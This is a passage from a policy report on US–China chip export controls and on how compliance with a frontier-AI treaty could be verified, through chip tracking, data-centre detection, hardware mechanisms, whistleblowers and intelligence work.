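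Suspicion has not stopped China from joining international discussions about AI. In February 2025, with the controls in force, a group of Chinese institutions launched a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main job was to represent China in these discussions. It did not seem equipped to test frontier models itself. Taking part in discussions commits China to little, so Beijing's reaction to hardware that could monitor China is a better test of distrust.

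American lawmakers had proposed putting location tracking in exported AI chips, and in July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring the idea. On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors, or hidden means of access. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the "security risks" of the H20, about two weeks after Washington lifted its ban on selling the chip.

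The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), cited the American proposals and a claim by unnamed American experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. It cited no test of an H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that they never should. It gave the example of the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found flaws that let users tamper with the system.

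The dispute suggests that China would reject monitoring features that Americans design and control to enforce an embargo. It is weaker evidence of how China would respond to features under a treaty, which might apply to chips in both countries and which Chinese engineers could examine first. The regulator may also have wanted to help Huawei. American officials had said publicly that H20 sales would hold Huawei back, and a security scare gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei instead.

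Still, American proposals to track chips have made a treaty harder in one respect. Anyone who now suggests a location feature for arms control will have to explain how it differs from the one Beijing treated as a threat. Washington would presumably be just as suspicious of a monitoring feature designed by Huawei. Nvidia has also publicly opposed hardware controls that users cannot switch off, though it accepts monitoring software that users know about and agree to.

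### A supply chain that outsiders cannot see

China already wanted its own chip industry, and the controls have pushed more customers toward it. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is tiny compared with Nvidia's, but by Epoch AI's figures it equals more than two-fifths of the compute now in China. Within a few years, most of China's compute could come from plants that send no sales records abroad.

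Those chips could still be tracked to some extent. Advanced chip plants are large and few, and for now many of Huawei's chips need foreign memory. Analysts already estimate Huawei's production by following its suppliers. Under a treaty, inspectors could count chips as they left the plant, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft requires. But they would need China's permission, whereas today Washington can get much of the information it wants by questioning Nvidia and TSMC.

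Timing makes this worse. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own use would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. During those five and a half to eight years, China will be trying to reduce its need for foreign chips.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS released its rule on rented chips on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia. The next day China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). On 18 November Xi met Trump at the airport, which CNA says he had never done for another leader. Their talks the next day produced the understanding on military AI that Bessent announced.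 China's account of the meeting did not mention chips.

Disputes over chips do not reliably stop AI talks. Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry protested in June when the United States moved to close what it called loopholes in its chip rules. In September, the two governments still agreed on a channel for AI incidents.

The November case is still weak evidence. The understanding is unwritten and requires little of either army. Beijing also had reasons unrelated to AI to stay calm. Chinese officials thought divisions within Trump's administration were behind the new curbs, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, so they had an incentive to stay close to the president. Rush Doshi, a former White House adviser on China, attributed the rule to the controversy around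 Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before. China might react differently to a restriction that Trump had planned to pressure it.

The rule may still affect the talks indirectly. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that AI safety talks have probably become less likely since the scandal over diverted Nvidia chips, because China sees infighting in Washington and does not know whom it can talk to.

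So far, China has mostly retaliated over chips by restricting minerals, as it did in October 2025 after the United States extended its blacklist. Analysts expect the same response if Congress passes the MATCH Act, which would press Japan and the Netherlands to restrict more chipmaking equipment. The AI dialogue could survive such retaliation if the two governments kept it separate from trade. But Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead both sets of talks, so a serious break over trade would also leave the AI talks without their leaders.

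Trade also affects the controls. According to American press reports, Trump put off tougher chip limits before his trip to China. "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there," he told reporters.

### What the Cold War embargo can show

From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted technology for the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). This informal body in Paris kept common lists of controlled goods, including advanced computers and machine tools. The embargo stayed in place even as Washington and Moscow agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963, to cap their long-range missiles in 1972 and to scrap a whole class of shorter-range ones in 1987.

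Shortly before the 1987 treaty, Americans learned that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had broken the embargo by selling the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Congress was angry and drew up sanctions, but the treaty went ahead, and it let each country's inspectors visit the other's missile sites.

This history shows that an embargo and arms control can coexist for a long time. It also shows that a rival with its own closed industry can accept limits, since Westerners could not visit Soviet missile plants for most of the Cold War. Moscow limited its missiles in return for limits on American ones, and did not need computers as a reward for signing. China might likewise care more about limits on American AI than about buying Nvidia's chips.

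Nobody can tell from the history whether CoCom helped or hindered arms control, because there was no Cold War without it for comparison. The United States was relaxing trade restrictions when it signed the 1972 agreements. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States tightened the embargo and shelved the next missile treaty. The invasion caused both, so the timing does not show that the embargo hindered agreement.

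The comparison with AI is also weak because China is far behind the United States in compute, partly as a result of the chip controls. By 1972, by contrast, the Soviet Union had roughly as many long-range missiles as the United States and had built them without Western help, so a cap froze a rough balance. With AI, an equal ceiling on training would restrict American developers first, but a freeze on the number of chips would make China's shortage permanent.

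### Why relief is hard to believe

Even if Washington offered to relax its chip controls, China would have to judge whether the relief would last. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored the sanctions, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping its commitments. Relief can also fail to arrive. A 1974 American law denied normal tariffs to the Soviet Union as long as it restricted emigration. Russia opened its borders in the early 1990s, but Congress did not stop applying the law to Russia until 2012, and presidents had to waive it in the meantime.

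Chip policy has been no steadier, as the reversals over the H20 showed, and BIS can tighten licensing again without approval from Congress. A law loosening the controls would be harder to reverse, but Congress seems more likely to tighten them. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects them to press for strict controls on high-end chips.

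Delivering relief from chip controls slowly would make a deal safer for Washington, but China would have to trust Washington more. Suppose, using invented values, that lasting relief would be worth 10 to China, relief that Washington cancelled after a year would be worth 2, and the limits China accepted in return would be a loss of 6. If q is the chance that relief lasts, China can expect to gain only if 10q + 2(1 − q) is more than 6, so q must be above 50 percent. If Washington delivered so slowly that cancelled relief was worth nothing, q would have to be above 60 percent.

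Washington has the opposite worry, because it cannot take back what it has delivered. In 1972 it let an American company sell the Soviet Union precision grinders for making miniature ball bearings. Critics later claimed that the grinders had improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. The claim remains disputed, but by the time critics made it, the machines were in Soviet factories. China would also give up something it could not get back, because inspectors would keep what they had learned even if China expelled them.

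| Form of relief | What Washington could withdraw later | What China would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computing power abroad | All further access | Models it had already trained |
| Finished chips | New sales, repairs and software support | The chips delivered so far |
| High-bandwidth memory | New sales | Its stockpile and the chips built with it |
| Chipmaking machines | Spare parts and servicing | The machines and the skill gained from using them |

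Relief from chip controls is worth less to China if Washington can easily withdraw it, but making it harder to withdraw increases the risk to Washington. Chips for Peace and Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement both face this problem because they reward compliance with a steady supply of chips. Finished chips may be the best compromise, since they are valuable immediately but lose value as newer ones appear.

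### Evidence that would separate the two arguments

The agreements reached so far don't show whether chip controls help or hinder, because they require so little of either country that China might have accepted them with or without the controls. A better test will come in 2027, when China's supplies of foreign memory and rented computing power should shrink. If the controls give Washington leverage, China is likely to raise them in AI talks again, as it did in Geneva, and offer something substantial in exchange for relief, such as an inventory of its largest data centres. If they mainly cause distrust, China is likely to cancel or downgrade AI meetings after each new restriction while continuing talks on subjects such as drugs or farm trade. If it cancelled talks on every subject at once, that would show only that relations were bad in general.

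Relaxing the controls would also test whether they are the main source of distrust. If they are, China should respond more warmly to American safety proposals after Washington eases them. The H20 chip is weak evidence against this, because China summoned Nvidia so soon after the ban ended. But Washington had relaxed the rule for only that chip, and was discussing tracking features at the same time.

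Washington could also offer to put the same monitoring feature in chips in both countries and let Chinese engineers take it apart first. If Beijing refused even that, it would probably be objecting to inspection itself, and lifting the controls would not change that.

The claim about a hidden supply chain is easier to check. Independent estimates now put the compute inside China at about 2 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If that range widens as Huawei's chips replace Nvidia's, China's separate supply chain is making its compute harder to count.

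## Can compliance be checked without exposing secrets?

An agreement to limit frontier AI would need inspectors, but inspectors who saw enough to prove that a country was complying might also see enough to weaken that country. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. It is especially awkward for AI because the same data centre may serve hospitals, banks and an army.

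### Why inspection can be dangerous

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. They can make a deal only if the monitoring state has a high enough chance of detecting cheating and does not gain too great a military advantage from what it learns. If the access it needs to detect cheating would also give it too great an advantage, the two states cannot make a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

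The first condition can be written as a formula. Suppose that in each period a secret programme costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success would bring the cheat G more than being caught would. S is the most the other state can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheat loses that reward if the programme succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapons, or if it fails and the other state detects it, which happens with probability τ. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, cheating does not pay if

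[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

With invented values of 0.1 for λ, 40 for G, 10 for S and 1 for k, the right side is 3 and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so τ must be at least 22 percent. If spies alone would give a 10 percent chance of detection, inspectors would have to raise it to 22 percent. In doing so, they might learn where a base is weakest or how to attack it.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several arms races. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful limits of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count without entering a shipyard. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side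 could monitor by itself.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a further difficulty, which is that states want to curb military competition in technology with both civilian and military uses without losing the civilian benefits. Suppose a Chinese data centre runs a hospital's diagnostic model and an air force's planning software on the same type of chip. An inspector can't prove that the air force is not training a forbidden model without learning something about its computing jobs. If the agreement exempts those jobs, they are the obvious place to hide the forbidden model. An inspector walking through the building could also note where the power and cooling equipment is, which would help anyone planning sabotage.

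*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover it. It still judges that the two sides could verify rules on data-centre computing after five years of serious effort, though not today. It sees much less prospect of verifying detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions would therefore be hard for either side to check, even if the two governments wrote it down.

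### The parts of the job

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checks on the computing a country has declared and checks for computing it has not. For declared work, inspectors must confirm that a model came from the training run the developer described and that it has the properties the rules require. They must also confirm that the known data centres did no undeclared work and that no other data centres exist.

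Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways of getting this evidence, which they call layers:

1. security features built into AI chips
2. devices that intercept the data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure physical signals such as power use
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence work.

In principle, a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and several together would cover one another's weaknesses. But the layers that use technology are mostly unbuilt or untested, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around them until research advances substantially. Their paper, which had not been peer-reviewed when it appeared, also covers only the use of thousands of chips for months at a time.

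### Counting chips from factory to data centre

New chips are the easiest to check, because so few plants make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a tracking system much like the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, with inspectors following each AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient today, but they do not work out how Washington and Beijing would check each other's enforcement. American inspectors would presumably need access to SMIC's plants, and Chinese inspectors to TSMC's in Arizona. Counting chips as they leave the factory would show how many a country can make, but not how it uses them.

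For chips already in use, the owners would declare what they have and inspectors would check a random sample. If 5 percent of the declared chips were missing, inspectors who asked to see 59 of them would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing, however many had been declared.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest doing this by post. The owner of a randomly chosen chip would have 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy or similar office, which would check it and send it back. In one fleet of 1,056 Nvidia chips, operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults, so a few more removals would be a small burden. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective, as they do site visits, but less invasive. Their scheme is meant for American export controls. A treaty would need a neutral office instead of an embassy, and a register of who owns which chip,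 which does not yet exist.

Staff at the office would have to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers, because checking labels is not enough, as the dummy servers in the Supermicro indictment show. Sampling can reveal that declared chips are missing, but it cannot find chips that nobody declared.

### Finding undeclared sites

A large data centre is hard to hide because of its heat. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits into about 2,000 square metres. A building that small does not normally have rows of cooling towers, so the towers stand out in satellite images. In its test, one automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that level.

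| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

Electricity records are of limited use for identifying data centers, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily day and night. A foreign inspector would also need the local utility's help to see the records.

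These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if someone were, inspectors could not fully rule out a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger one would be difficult to conceal. The 10,000 figure for reliable detection comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Paper records can reduce the number of chips that investigators would have to search for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

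Whether this is good enough depends on what the treaty forbids. At the efficiency assumed for earlier examples, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need almost ten months to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which gives spies some time to find it. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A site with 1,000 H100s could reach that limit in a month and would probably go undetected by satellite.

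### Checking what declared chips compute

Inspectors could compare a data centre's declared work with signals measured from outside the chips, because training and inference tend to use power, memory and network connections differently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. That result comes from data centres whose operators were not trying to fool the classifiers, and nobody has systematically tested how well the classifiers work when operators do try.

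Researchers have begun to study dishonest operators. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current an H200 GPU draws during training, inference and unrelated work, including when training is hidden within declared inference. A single chip is a much easier case than a data centre in which thousands of chips share jobs and power supplies.

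A power reading might show that training took place, but not which model the developer trained. To let inspectors check this, the developer could save the model's weights at intervals and record which data it used between them. Inspectors would then repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training to see whether one saved version leads to the next. Since this requires the developer's code and data, they would have to do it on a small cluster that both sides had inspected and secured. The cluster would output only whether the results matched. Baker and colleagues write that building such clusters is still unfinished work, as is finding ways to detect code and data designed to deceive this kind of test.

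Inspectors would also have to compare the total computation of all declared jobs with what the chips could have done. For example, 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. If inspectors could estimate that total only to within 10 percent, they could miss 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for a training run at the draft treaty's limit. The same error would matter much less if the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP.

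*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a cluster. These would give inspectors raw evidence of how the cluster's owner used the chips. Inspectors would still have to decide whether that use was allowed, and the method would not find undeclared chips.

If none of these checks satisfied a rival, the draft treaty would have the owner switch the chips off, and inspectors could confirm that they stayed off. This is the most reliable check and exposes the fewest secrets, but the owner can't use the chips.

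### How far away is the chip?

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into a chip or server that reports on or limits its location or use. The simplest one measures how quickly a chip answers a message. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has. The server checks the signature and how long the reply took.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 5 × 300 = 1,500 kilometres of the server. The true distance is probably under 1,000 kilometres, since light in optical fibre moves at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum and equipment along the way adds delay.

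If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, which rules out all of mainland China. It could still be in Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta or Bangkok. The same reply to a server in Taipei would prove little of use, because the chip could be in Shanghai or Shenzhen. Inspectors would therefore need several servers near the places they were worried about.

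A slow reply proves even less, since a chip in the next room can reply late if its message takes a long route. The calculation is also valid only if the key is inside the chip and nobody has tampered with the server. Even a perfect result would not show what the chip was computing or who was renting it, so a Chinese company could be using it from Shanghai.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the software version of this method as near-term. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Two sources cite the same 2024 study but give different costs. That taxonomy gives less than $1 million over several years, while Avellar and Grunewald give up to $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Even the highest annual figure is only about what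 400 H100s cost in 2025.

### Chips that report on their own work

Attestation means that a chip produces a signed statement about itself, such as which version of its software it is running. The H100 can already do this with a key fixed in the chip during manufacture. Cloud customers use such features to make sure the owner of a rented computer cannot read their data. Under a treaty, a chip might attest that a training run had stayed under a limit, without revealing the model.

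The existing feature was designed for commercial security, and a government with its own laboratory and physical possession of the chip is a much stronger opponent than a cloud company trying to read its customers' data. Researchers repeatedly found ways into Intel's SGX, an earlier system for protecting data from a computer's owner. The taxonomy also reports that current AI chips cannot attest to a job spread over many chips, as any frontier training run would be, though Nvidia has indicated that later chips will.

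Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would go further. Engineers would put a second processor beside the AI chip and seal both in an enclosure that detects intrusion. This guarantee processor would monitor every instruction and all data going in or out. It could count the operations in a training run, enforce a limit, or prove that the chip had not done something. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys or permanently disable the chip. The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but say that strong physical security could take several years to develop.

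| Mechanism | Readiness | Cost | Who must trust whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location by signal delay | Near-term | Estimates run from under $1 million in total to $12.5 million a year | Inspectors trust the chip's key and the servers; the owner trusts the added software |
| Attestation | On sale for ordinary security; needs research to resist a government | No overall estimate; owners may have to replace insecure chips | Both sides trust the company that designed the chip and the plant that made it |
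| FlexHEG | Needs research; no working prototype | Unknown, and it may slow the chip | Both sides trust the guarantee processor, the seal and the factory |
| External sensors and network taps | Partly existing technology; needs research | Inspectors must make and install devices at each site and build a trusted cluster | Both sides inspect the devices before use |

China's summons of Nvidia over the H20 suggests that establishing trust may be harder than solving the engineering problems. Open designs would help, but engineers from both countries would still have to confirm that the finished chip matched the design, which Baker and colleagues list as another unsolved problem.

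External devices avoid part of this difficulty because each side can take them apart beforehand. They can also be added to chips without trustworthy security of their own. They cannot switch a chip off, whereas FlexHEGs could, and a government might accept a device that reports on its data centres but refuse one that would let a rival disable them. One proposed solution is to require several governments to approve a shutdown.

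*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that these devices need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. Nuclear inspectors rely on the same principle. A broken seal would give the other side a reason to demand an explanation, even though it would not prove that a country had trained a forbidden model. Requiring only evidence of tampering makes the devices easier to engineer, but someone still has to decide how many broken seals to tolerate.

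### Learning from staff and spies

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, and they are among the few methods that could reveal an undeclared site. But a government can undermine both by choosing loyal staff and intimidating them.

The chance that someone will expose a secret project depends heavily on how many people work on it. If each member independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ for a project of n people. That is 87 percent for 200 people and 18 percent for 20. The 1 percent is invented, and people who watch one another would not decide independently. A project that replaced most of its researchers with AI would therefore be much safer from whistleblowers.

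Money and protection could make insiders more likely to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But a Chinese engineer who reported a military project would risk much more than a career, and might care more about getting relatives out of the country than about money.

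National intelligence agencies can start monitoring compliance without the other side's consent. But their findings are hard to use in a dispute, because showing the evidence may expose the source, and a third country has little reason to take either agency's word. Intelligence works best with a right of inspection, so that inspectors can follow up on a tip.

### The hardest limits to check

A cap on training compute becomes less effective as methods improve, so some treaty proposals would also restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that inspectors could use to enforce such restrictions, but it does not specify which research a treaty should ban.

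Most methods of checking compliance suit organisations that inspectors already know about. Resident auditors could work inside AI companies, as American regulators have done at nuclear power plants since 1978. An AI could also read a company's code and tell inspectors only whether it contained a banned method. Inspectors would have to know that the AI had seen all the code and that nobody had manipulated the AI.

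Small experiments are much harder to detect. A study that Scher cites examined the improvements in methods used to build two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that developers had discovered about half of these improvements with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The draft treaty would not require the owner of eight H100s to register the chips.

But ideas that work in a small experiment often fail in a large model, and testing them at scale takes many more chips. Scher therefore suggests that inspectors review the code of every large training run on monitored chips for methods that were unknown when the treaty began. A secret group might still discover a new method, but it could not use it in a monitored data centre without showing it to inspectors.

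Scher guesses that a criminal ban would itself cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. The estimate also concerns people who obey the law, whereas a rival government would worry most about a project run by the other government.

Scher considers a secret data centre the most difficult problem, especially once AI can do the research. Today a hidden project needs chips and rare experts, and inspectors can look for either. If AI replaced the experts, the project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Monitoring what AI systems do in declared data centres would not help if that copy ran elsewhere.

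### Trends that make checking harder

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks which developments, such as the spread of chips, could later leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all wanted to. Most AI computing power is still in a few large data centres, but the absolute number of chips outside them is what matters to a treaty. Even if inspectors could account for 95 percent of the world's chips, about a million would remain unaccounted for.

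A second trend is training spread over many sites. If developers could train a dangerous model on small clusters in different cities, each cluster might be too small to require registration or to be noticed from space. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. These models are far from the frontier, but frontier companies are working on the technique too. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but admits that a competent opponent might defeat the traffic monitoring.

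Better training methods also make projects harder to detect, because they reduce the number of chips needed. At the slowest rate Barnett cites, a threefold saving each year, a project that needs 10,000 H100s today would need 1,000 in a little over two years. That would take it from a size that satellites can usually find to one that they probably cannot. At the fastest rate, the same reduction would take about seven months. Barnett considers such progress almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a method.

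The last trend is the training of dangerous models, and nobody can yet prove that such a model has been deleted. Normal training leaves many copies of the weights on different machines and in saved checkpoints, so even a complete record of the run would not prove that every copy was gone. Inspectors would therefore have to watch every cluster able to run the model.

To slow some of this erosion, Barnett recommends tracking existing chips now, keeping chipmaking concentrated, and giving small customers cloud access instead of selling them hardware. The November 2026 rule on rented chips partly works against the cloud recommendation, because a Chinese company that can no longer rent a few hundred H100s in Malaysia has more reason to buy or smuggle chips that inspectors would later have to find.

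### What could begin now

Within about a year, the United States and China could declare their large data centres, check a random sample of the chips in them and search for undeclared sites of more than about 10 megawatts. They could also set up whistleblower channels and use signal delay to locate newer networked Nvidia chips. Inspectors could confirm that chips were switched off. These measures would reveal little about secret work inside the data centres, so they are the easiest for an army to tolerate. They would suit a first agreement to exchange inventories, or a cap on the number of chips in large sites.

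To verify a limit on training, the two sides would need to confirm what thousands of running chips are computing without seeing the models or data. This would require sensors, sealed enclosures and a jointly secured cluster. Harack and colleagues estimate that it would take five years with a serious effort, which neither government has announced. Building verification into the chips themselves would probably take longer, because new chips must first replace the old ones.

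No known method can prove that a developer has deleted a model or that no small computing cluster remains hidden. Testers also can't establish the most a model can do, which is a particular problem for a treaty that takes effect only when auditors find danger. Enforcing a ban on research that a few people, or a few copies of an AI, could do on eight chips would depend mainly on informers and luck.

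An agreement can work despite some of these gaps. In Gan's example, monitoring had to catch only about a third of breakouts in time to deter them. The kind of violation that goes undetected matters more than the number. Missing a small experiment is tolerable if turning it into a dangerous model still takes a large data centre, but much less so if it can be done without one.

Barnett doubts that leaders would accept intrusive inspection today, but notes that Washington and Moscow accepted it in the START nuclear weapons treaties despite deep distrust. Political conditions can also change quickly. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Jane Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control between enemies possible. If such an opening came before anyone had built and tested the verification equipment, rival governments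 could agree only to what they could already check.
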